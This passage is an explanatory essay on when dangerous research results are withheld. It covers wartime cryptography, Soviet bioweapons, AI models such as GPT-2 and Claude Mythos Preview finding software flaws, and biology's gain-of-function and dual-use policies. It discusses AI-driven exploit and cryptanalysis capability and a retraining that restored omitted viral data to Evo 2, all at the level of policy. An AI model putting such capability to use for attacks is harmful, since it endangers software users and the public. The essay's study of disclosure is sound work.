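| Agreeing on a secret key over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2 years |
| Digital signatures | Not found | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | None |

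GCHQ's lead shrank as the work became more practical, and it had no lead on digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Schneier attributes this to the agency's purpose. A military organisation mostly deals with its own members, whereas businesses and private individuals need to communicate securely with strangers, so GCHQ had the mathematics but did not see what it could be used for. In this case, secrecy kept the discovery from the people most likely to find a use for it.

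Outsiders remained wrong about who had been first for 21 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper, until GCHQ chose to correct them. Diffie heard a rumour about the British work and visited Ellis in 1982, but Ellis would say very little. GCHQ began to put the work online in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* describes the release as a series of six papers written between 1970 and 1987. Many specialists found out casually. The computer scientist Matt Blaze, in *secret history of the development of PK crypto* (1997), told a mailing list to look at the website and called the paper there the most interesting he had seen in a while.

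Cryptography is another example of a military lead. In 1974, IBM researchers designing an encryption standard for the US government discovered a powerful way of attacking such codes. They kept it secret at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's counterpart to GCHQ, and academics published the same method about 16 years later. The designers had secretly strengthened the standard against this attack, though critics at the time suspected the NSA of weakening it.

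### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Soon afterwards it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian maker of vaccines and other medical products. Biopreparat did make these, but its main purpose was to develop biological weapons. The cover worked because much of the equipment could serve either purpose and the convention provided for no inspections.

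Western governments had suspicions long before they had proof. In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected an accidental release, but some respected scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet account plausible.

In the early 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union's allies in Southeast Asia of spreading a poison called "yellow rain". Meselson and others showed that many of the samples were bee droppings, which gave people who had followed the dispute some reason to doubt the government's next accusation.

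Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 during a trip to France. He described a network of institutes and a programme meant for strategic war, far larger and more ambitious than Western intelligence had believed. British and American inspectors visited several sites in January 1991, where their hosts still denied everything. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account. By then the West had underestimated the programme for about 15 years.

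Outside scientists solved the Sverdlovsk case only after the secrecy had weakened. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak, and Meselson took a team to the city. They interviewed the victims' families and mapped where each victim had been during the day in early April. Most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the military laboratory, and farm animals had died along the same line. The team reported in *Science* in 1994 that the anthrax had come through the air, which contradicted the view Meselson had earlier found plausible.

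Soviet scientists made the opposite mistake about the United States. It had ended its offensive programme in 1969, but many people in Biopreparat assumed that the programme had continued in secret, because each side knew the other could hide one. Alibek wrote that he believed this until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of such a programme.

### Does the military have better AI than the companies?

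Armed forces are much less likely to have a secret lead of many years in large AI models than they were in cryptography in 1973, though people often infer from such cases that they must have one. Training large AI models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and companies own most of these. In 1973, intelligence agencies employed many of the world's cryptography specialists, and a good idea in the field needed little more than paper.

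In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, companies' share of AI computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The most powerful government machine was El Capitan, which the United States built for nuclear weapons research. It had about 22% of the computing power of the largest company machine, which belonged to Elon Musk's xAI. The dataset covers only a minority of the world's AI computers and would miss a secret one. But a secret machine large enough to compete would be hard to hide, because it would need a great deal of electricity and a large share of the chips that very few companies make.

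The American government's purchases also suggest that it has no better AI models of its own than the commercial ones. In 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, arranged to run one of OpenAI's models on its supercomputer. That July the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026 it quarrelled publicly with Anthropic, which refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon would have had little reason to fight over those terms if it had a better model of its own.

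China's armed forces also appear to rely on outside developers. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese military tenders and patents referred repeatedly to DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. In September 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a study of more than 2,800 AI-related contract notices from the Chinese military, dated 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence firms and research institutes won the most contracts, but many of the other suppliers were universities and fairly young private companies.

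The evidence is weaker for China than for the United States, since the most sensitive contracts presumably never appear in public notices. Biopreparat also shows that a closed state can hide a very large effort inside civilian institutions. But a secret Chinese project would need the same scarce chips that Chinese companies need, and American export controls have made the best ones harder to get.

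The Pentagon doesn't have to publish the list of AI uses that most federal agencies must release, and companies have adapted models for classified networks, where the public cannot test them. Such a model may be much better than a public one at a particular military task, because the armed forces have intelligence reports, sensor recordings and details of weapons that no company can collect. A small secret team could also find a better training method, as Cocks found a better code, but it would need a lot of computing power to test the method on the largest models.

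A government can also get ahead of the public without a secret laboratory of its own, by seeing a company's model before release. Its lead then depends on how long the company waits to disclose the model.

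## When is a result too dangerous to publish?

Researchers outside the military also keep some results secret because they consider them dangerous, usually without any law requiring it. The usual argument is that a result is too dangerous to publish if it would help people trying to cause harm more than it would help people trying to prevent it. That depends largely on how quickly defenders can act on the result and whether attackers would soon find it anyway. Who decides also matters, because one optimistic group can publish a result that several others have chosen to withhold.

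### How true information causes harm

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the ways that spreading true information can do harm. In a data hazard, the danger is in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough, because a skilled team that learns something is possible may be able to work out the details. An attention hazard can arise even when the facts are already public, because attackers have many options and a warning about one draws their attention to it.

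Publishing a result without its method therefore removes the data hazard but may leave the idea hazard in place. Complete silence can also backfire. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable, as Flerov did when papers on fission stopped appearing.

Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of knowledge are so large, and he did not conclude that scientists should generally be more secretive. He didn't try to estimate how common or serious these harms are, so his catalogue is of limited help to someone deciding whether to publish a particular paper.

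### Who gains more, attackers or defenders?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to decide whether to publish a result. Publication helps an attacker only if the attacker can use the result and would not have obtained it otherwise. It therefore most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Who they are depends on what the researchers release. A new idea mostly helps experts, while a trained model's weights help people who could not afford to train one.

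Defenders benefit from publication if a remedy exists and they can spread it cheaply. Software flaws usually meet both conditions, since programmers can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates deliver it. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. There is hardly any remedy for nuclear weapons, and a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone defend against them. Some pathogens are nearly as hard to defend against.

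Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to resemble the locks more than the software, because it often exploits how people deal with one another. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which nobody can patch and few would want to give up. Software that detects fake speech might help, but running it on ordinary calls would mean surveillance and false alarms, and attackers can train their systems to evade detectors.

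In "The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge: Does Publishing AI Research Reduce Misuse?" (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. They had no measurements of actual harm. They also deliberately left out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth and better science, so a result that would make misuse worse could still be worth publishing.

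Their most debatable advice is that researchers should disregard the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This is sensible if other groups follow the same rule, but otherwise a group that stays silent gives up the credit and delays the harm only briefly.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose that five groups independently discover the same harmful result, and that each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 67%. With ten groups it would be 89%. In general, if each of N groups has a probability p of making the mistake, the chance of publication is

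1 − (1 − p)^N.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises even if every group is careful and wants only what is best for everyone, because the most optimistic group decides for all of them. One of their examples is the design of the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew it, and all four kept it secret. But the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced it together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

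Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, for instance by holding a majority vote. In the example above, three of the five groups would then have to make the same mistake, which has only about a 6% chance of happening. Groups that cannot talk to each other could each demand stronger evidence of safety before publishing, and the more groups there are, the stronger that evidence should be.

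These figures assume that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same flawed study, they will tend to be wrong together, so the chance of publication will be closer to 20% and a vote will help less. A majority vote will also sometimes block a harmless result.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their principle. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on the leak among officials with access to them. A reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, builds on this admission and argues that unilateral action has usually been beneficial. But people may be more likely to remember mavericks who turned out to be right than those who did damage.

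The same arithmetic limits how much progress can stay hidden. A result that many groups have found independently will probably become public, so the secrets that last are mostly those known to only a few groups, such as GCHQ's work on cryptography.

### GPT-2 and the first attempts at rules

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI published a paper and a small version of the model but withheld the weights of the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security, where researchers give a software maker time to fix a flaw before telling the public. The comparison was imperfect because no software fix could stop readers from believing fake news.

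OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University had already published their own replica of the full model in August. They said it took about $50,000 of computing. Shevlane and Dafoe report that the students wanted to show that partial publication was futile. A team at the University of Washington had also built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, because it thought defenders needed to study one. The team published the code and at first gave the largest version only to researchers who asked by email.

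Withholding GPT-2's weights delayed determined outsiders by about six months. The lack of visible misuse suggests that OpenAI had overestimated the danger, though some misuse may have gone unnoticed because automated text is hard to detect. The delay was short because the method was public and training was cheap. Training a leading model now costs far more, so withholding its weights keeps it from most people for longer.

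The episode led AI researchers to discuss rules for publication. In 2021 the Partnership on AI recommended that authors describe the possible harms of their work and that research leaders consider those harms early in a project, when plans are easier to change. It also wanted managers to commend researchers who point out risks, and conferences to review risky papers separately. These recommendations are voluntary, and they describe how to make a decision without specifying which results are too dangerous to publish.

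### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), by Anthropic's researchers, explains that the model could find complex software flaws, turn them into working attacks, and chain several attacks together. These abilities were one of the main reasons Anthropic limited access to it.

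Anthropic gave access to companies and organisations that could repair important software. *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence* (Tarre, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others, along with about 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

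Anthropic published a good deal about Claude Mythos Preview, including a system card and a technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). According to Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), fewer than 1% of the potential flaws found by then had been fully patched, so Anthropic promised to reveal the details of some of them later. In the meantime, it published cryptographic hashes to prove the date of its reports, but outsiders can't use the hashes to tell whether the flaws are real.

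Outsiders could check the model's general ability sooner. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute found that it was a step up from earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. Outsiders therefore knew roughly how capable the model was, even though few of them could use it. They seldom know this about a company's internal models.

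Shevlane and Dafoe's argument supports delay more strongly here than it did for GPT-2. Defenders can patch the weaknesses that AI uses to attack software, so extra time helps them. The framework's favourable view of disclosure in computer security assumes that patches arrive promptly, but the low share of patched flaws shows that repairs had become the bottleneck. An AI model can find flaws much faster than people can check and fix them.

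The head start was fairly short. According to mythos.one, an unofficial website, Anthropic released two successors on June 9, about two months later. Fable 5 was available to the public but passed high-risk requests to an older model. Trusted partners could use Mythos 5 with fewer restrictions.

### The attack on HAWK

Anthropic published much more about another of Mythos Preview's discoveries. HAWK is a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. It was a candidate in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model, with occasional human guidance, found a better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The attack cut the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a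 factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies of the paper to the US government and industry partners. On July 28 it published the full paper and demonstration code, and announced the attack in a post to NIST's public mailing list. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day.

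Full publication was an easy decision because nobody was using HAWK to protect anything. The remedy was to withdraw it, and such competitions exist to find weaknesses before adoption. Anthropic also published an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The attack does not threaten full AES. Anthropic acknowledged that researchers have yet to decide what to do if an AI model breaks a system that people depend on.

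Some of the delay came from checking the result, not from concern about its danger. The model took about a week to devise the AES attack, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked. As AI models produce more results, the time people need to check them may account for more of the delay in disclosure.

### Proof without disclosure

Google had already faced the harder case, in which people do depend on the system. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects Bitcoin, other cryptocurrencies and much internet traffic, and a large enough quantum computer could break it. On March 31, 2026, Google's quantum computing group announced that this would take a much smaller machine than experts had thought. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical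 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break the cryptography in minutes. That is about a twentieth of the number of qubits in the earlier estimate.

Babbush and colleagues withheld their quantum circuits, the exact sequences of operations a quantum computer would perform to break existing cryptography, because replacing that cryptography worldwide will take years. But publishing the claim without evidence could also do damage, since an unfounded scare might destroy confidence in a currency. They therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

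Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains zero-knowledge proofs with a program that adds two secret numbers. The proof shows that the program ran correctly and produced 5, but a reader can't tell whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In Google's proof, the secret input was a circuit. A public program tested the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, stopped if any answer was wrong, and checked that the numbers of qubits and resource-intensive operations stayed below stated limits. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing.

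The proof covered one step of the attack, adding two points on the curve, which the full attack repeats many times. The estimates of the machine's size and speed also depended on assumptions about future hardware, and nobody can verify those assumptions with such a proof.

Trail of Bits, a security company, then found bugs in Google's program and used them to forge a proof of an impossibly good circuit. Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims. Readers can accept a zero-knowledge proof without trusting the scientists, as long as they trust the software.

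The secret lasted two months, until Schrottenloher (2026) published circuits in June in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. They needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer of the resource-intensive operations. Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who had found the withheld circuits, congratulated him the same day. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) says that Google's earlier papers contained the key technique and that he had not expected the secret to last the year.

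Gidney gives three reasons why this kind of secrecy will usually fail, two of which match Bostrom's hazards. Announcing a secret attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals and hostile governments also learn from the announcement whom to threaten. He concludes, "We should just publish openly."

The announcement led to a public contest in which more than a hundred participants and their AI agents tried to improve the circuits. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 26 the best entry had a resource score less than half of Google's. The contest's task was slightly easier, but a version adapted for the full attack also used fewer qubits and fewer resource-intensive operations than Google's circuits.

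Google's proof thus did not keep the method secret, but it was good evidence for the estimate, which Schrottenloher's circuits confirmed. Roughly ten months before the March announcement, Gidney had cut the resources needed for this part of the attack by a factor of about ten. Until the announcement, anyone relying on published work greatly overestimated those resources. He attributes some of the delay to his habit of moving between projects, and some to colleagues who doubted that publishing was wise.

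### Is danger an excuse?

The main objection to withholding dangerous results is that companies can cite danger as a respectable reason to keep valuable methods from competitors. Bostrom himself warned that policies restricting information have often served special interests. With GPT-4, for example, outsiders could not tell how much OpenAI withheld for safety and how much for competitive advantage.

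Mythos Preview raises the same suspicion. Calling a model too dangerous to release is good publicity, and some of the organisations that got access were large potential customers. But Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepted the company's reasoning in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

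One test of whether a company is withholding a result to prevent misuse is whether it gives vetted outsiders access. A company has much less reason to refuse trustworthy experts if it is worried only about misuse than if it is worried about competitors. Another test is whether the company sets a date or condition for release. Many dangers shrink once defenders have acted, so the company should be able to say what it is waiting for. In computer security, for example, researchers commonly wait 30 days after a patch becomes available before publishing the details of a vulnerability.

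| What stayed private | Vetted outsiders with access | Date or condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Larger versions of GPT-2 | Several university groups | Release in stages over nine months |
| AlphaFold 3's code | None at first; a journal reviewer asked in vain | Within six months, promised after protests |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 partners at first, and British government testers | Details of flaws promised later; no general release planned |
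| Attack on HAWK | HAWK's designers, US government, industry partners | Coordinated publication after designers had seen it |
| Google's quantum circuits | Co-authors at Stanford and the Ethereum Foundation | None announced |

AlphaFold 3 does worst on these tests, which fits the other evidence that DeepMind's reasons were largely commercial. The second test can mislead, however. Google set no date for releasing its circuits, but it had little to sell, and it published a simulator that helped others check its work.

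It also helps to compare what a company withholds with the danger it describes. Google published what defenders needed for planning but withheld what an attacker would need. OpenAI withheld even the amount of computing power used to train GPT-4, which would interest a competitor but be of little use to a fraudster. The cost of secrecy to the company is informative too, because a company that withholds a product loses sales, while one that sells the product and hides the method may lose nothing.

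A company can pass all these tests by choosing friendly outsiders or setting a condition that it never expects to meet. A company with commercial motives may also be right about the danger. Independent measurements, such as the British evaluations of Mythos Preview, are therefore better evidence of danger than anything outsiders can infer about its motives.

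## How has biology handled results judged dangerous?

Biologists have nearly always ended up releasing results that others considered too dangerous to publish, usually in full and within about a year. Editors and governments have struggled to agree on who should decide what gets published, and have found it even harder to share the details with only some people. The United States now relies mainly on choosing which experiments to fund. Some researchers who build AI tools for biology have started to restrict data.

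### From Asilomar to an advisory board

The field's best-known agreement limited experiments, not publication. In July 1974, American biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they understood the risks better. About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into rules for the research it funded.

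The scientists at Asilomar worried about accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda, although the Soviet Union was secretly developing them at the time. The risks turned out to be smaller than many had feared, so the NIH later relaxed its rules but never abolished them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the nearly 50-year-old rules with a policy on all biological hazards. Asilomar probably succeeded because the scientists acted before anyone had a dangerous result, so nobody had to give up a finished paper.

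In 2001, the *Journal of Virology* published in full a paper by Australian researchers who had been looking for a way to control mouse populations. They had found that a genetically modified mousepox virus killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary virus. Mousepox does not endanger people, but it is related to smallpox, and a similar change might conceivably help smallpox evade its vaccine. According to Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, the Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another group might otherwise make the same kind of change to a contagious virus without realising the danger.

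Critics said that information about strengthening a virus like smallpox could only do harm. Some experts replied that the paper had shown a vaccine alone would not be enough and had prompted work on smallpox drugs. Holtcamp (2012), in *One Study, Two Paths*, points out that neither the researchers nor the journal's editors had access to classified information about who might possess smallpox. They therefore had to judge the danger knowing little about who might misuse the paper.

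After anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in late 2001, journals came under more pressure to screen what they published. In February 2003, 32 editors and scientists issued a joint statement in *Science*, *Nature* and other journals. They said papers need enough detail for others to reproduce the work, but an editor may occasionally conclude that a paper would do more harm than good, in which case the authors should change it or the journal should not publish it. The statement left each journal to work out how to judge such papers, and few did so formally. Holtcamp describes a later survey of 400 life science journals. Of the 155 that replied, only about 12 had a written policy. One editor had handled such papers without having heard the term "dual use".

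Dual-use research produces results that can be used for both good and harm. The term became common in biology after a 2004 study by the US National Research Council, known as the Fink report after its chairman, the geneticist Gerald Fink. Fink's committee listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, including any that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen easier to transmit. The committee wanted scientists to do most of the reviewing themselves, with advice from a national board.

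The government then created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, its 25 voting members include experts in microbiology, national security, law enforcement and scientific publishing. The board can only give advice. In 2005 it supported publishing the reconstruction of the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, and *Science* printed the paper.

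That same year, a government department asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish a paper on how terrorists could poison the milk supply with botulinum toxin. The journal published it anyway, arguing that open inquiry ultimately makes the public safer. In 2007 the NSABB proposed a system for identifying dual-use research early, but *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* notes that the proposal still had no official response in late 2011.

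### The bird flu papers

By 2011, the bird flu H5N1 had killed more than half of the few hundred people known to have caught it, nearly all of them from birds. That September, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu spreads among people. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had obtained a similar result by a different method. Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

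In December 2011, all 23 NSABB members voted to recommend that the journals publish the papers only after removing the details that others would need to repeat the experiments. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* explains that the board thought the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse. The board also worried that other laboratories might have accidents while repeating the work. It still wanted the details to be available to people with a good reason to see them, such as health officials watching for dangerous mutations in birds.

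The journals and the researchers agreed, but *Science* wanted a written government plan for supplying the missing details to every responsible scientist who asked. No such plan emerged. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on". The United States also could not classify Dutch research, and its 1985 directive on fundamental research made it awkward to share an unclassified paper with only some scientists.

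In February 2012, at the end of a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The American government then asked the NSABB to consider revised versions of both papers. In March the board voted for full publication of both, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. The revised papers contained more information about how the viruses spread, and Fouchier's made clear that the ferrets that caught the virus through the air had not died. The board's consensus was that the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed.

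According to Berns, the failure to make redaction work also influenced the decision, so the reversal does not show that the board was wrong in December. But it shows that people who had heard Fouchier's description without seeing the data had good reason to overestimate what his virus could do.

The Dutch government treated the paper as a sensitive export and required Fouchier to get a licence before sending the revised version abroad. It granted the licence in April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The dispute had delayed the details by about half a year and made the papers famous. Review at this stage came too late to keep the work secret, because Fouchier had already spoken about it at a conference and colleagues, editors and reviewers had seen the manuscripts.

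In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues also announced a 60-day pause on work that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The pause lasted until January 2013, when they ended it, saying that some countries had met the conditions for resuming. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, reports that the NIH had by then drafted rules for funding such work and discussed them with flu researchers from around the world. The pause thus gave the government time to write rules, which the redaction plan had not done.

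### A toxin and a recreated virus

In 2013, two researchers in California reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently did not neutralise. They asked the journal to publish their work without the toxin's genetic sequence, which other researchers would normally expect to see. The journal agreed because nobody had an antitoxin for it.

The decision also limited the number of laboratories that could look for an antitoxin. When the California researchers eventually shared the strain, other laboratories found that the toxin was less unusual than they had claimed and that an existing antitoxin worked against it. For about two years, outsiders had little choice but to accept a threat that a few tests could have largely ruled out. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can make it harder to assess a danger. The microbiologist Paul Keim, who had chaired the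 NSABB during the H5N1 dispute, later wrote that it was unethical to hold back competitors for personal or commercial reasons when public health was at stake.

Horsepox, a relative of smallpox, has probably died out in nature. A group led by David Evans at the University of Alberta recreated it from synthetic DNA, with money from Tonix, an American drug company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Evans told a WHO committee about the work in 2016, and *Science* reported it in July 2017, while the group was still looking for a journal. Critics feared that the full paper would help someone recreate smallpox. Two journals turned the paper down, but *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018 after the journal's dual-use committee decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

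Gregory Lewis, the lead author of *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, suggested at the time that the publication of the horsepox work might be an example of the unilateralist's curse, since the authors needed only one journal to accept their paper. American dual-use rules would not have stopped the work, because it was done in Canada with private money and horsepox was not on the American list of dangerous agents.

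### American policy since 2012

After the H5N1 dispute, American officials tried to identify dangerous research before it began. They have changed the rules several times since.

| Measure | Research covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policy, March 2012 | Work on 15 listed pathogens and toxins that might have any of seven effects, such as making them more transmissible | Funders assess the risks and require a plan to reduce them |
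| Funding pause, October 2014 | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals | New funding stops until a policy is ready |
| Framework, 2017 | Work expected to create a highly transmissible and virulent human pathogen | Department of Health and Human Services reviews proposals before funding |
| Combined policy, May 2024 | Both earlier categories, with more pathogens and experiments | Officials planned to apply it from May 6, 2025 |
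| Executive order, May 2025 | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research | Agencies suspend funding until a new policy is ready |
| Current policy, July 2026 | Work on any pathogen that might have any of seven effects with serious consequences for society | Funding ban, with outside review of borderline proposals |

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. Most of it is harmless, but in policy debates the term usually means making a pathogen more dangerous. The 2014 pause followed accidents in which government laboratories mishandled anthrax and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. None involved gain-of-function research. The pause affected 18 projects, 7 of which later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

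The 2017 framework ended the pause for health research. It allowed a project to create a pathogen only if that pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a virus would never have arisen outside the laboratory, knowing how to fight it has little value, and the research is the main way it could escape. He criticises the 2024 policy for dropping this requirement.

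Officials reviewed only four proposals under the framework in seven years. They approved two with changes, funded only the less risky part of a third, and rejected the fourth. Yet 63 of 361 biosafety professionals in a survey Epstein cites said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some respondents may have misunderstood the definition, and several may have worked at the same institution. But much of this research may also have escaped review, so the number of reviews is a poor measure of how much was done.

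Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review under the 2024 policy, though fewer than under an earlier proposal. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he would give the policy an A minus. He was disappointed that the government would not tell the public much about the projects it reviewed.

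On May 5, 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. His executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), also told agencies to suspend dangerous gain-of-function research. Universities had already prepared to follow the original policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The deadline passed in September without a new policy, and Reason (2025) reported signs that the NIH was still funding risky virus research.

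The United States Government (2026) issued the new policy in July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that seeks to produce, or has a substantial risk of producing, one of the seven effects, if the result could seriously harm society. Wain-Hobson (2026) points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of these effects were already in the Fink report. If a project merely might have the potential to produce such an effect, a single independent board must review it before an agency can fund it. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life science funding for up to five years.

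The policy does little to restrict publication directly. It suggests that journals review risky papers more strictly, and it lets funders require scientists to warn a journal before submitting one. Universities and companies that receive federal life science money must tell their main funder about any risky research they do with other money, but the government can treat these reports as confidential business information. So officials may learn about privately funded work that the public never hears of. Banning risky private research altogether would require a new law.

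NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects on hold until the agency could issue detailed instructions. The policy sets the deadline for those instructions at 120 days in one place and 180 in another. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gave mid-November as the expected effective date for the rules, but NIH does not appear to have published its instructions by early December.

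### Restricting data for biological AI

The new policy allows purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new organisms, unless it involves a foreign country or institution the government considers a concern. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will monitor the use of AI in biology instead of refusing to fund it. So far, researchers have set most of the limits on biological AI themselves.

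One method is to leave dangerous data out of an AI model's training data. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners released Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA from across the tree of life. It can predict the effects of mutations and write new genetic sequences. The developers published the model's weights, code and training data, from which they had excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Their tests confirmed that the model performed poorly on these viruses.

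Leaving data out of a model's training is easier than redacting a paper, because nobody has to guard a secret, but anyone can get the missing data from public databases. Later in 2025, James Black and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans and restored some of the missing ability. The gain was modest. On one test the retrained model scored 0.6, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Leaving out data makes misuse harder, but a skilled group may be able to work around the omission.

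Omitting data also affects how outsiders judge progress. Anyone who looked only at Evo 2's results on human viruses would underestimate what the same technique could do with all the available data. The developers were open about what they had omitted, so careful readers could allow for it. Researchers have used AI models to design new viruses that infect bacteria but not people, which RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) describes as a warning sign.

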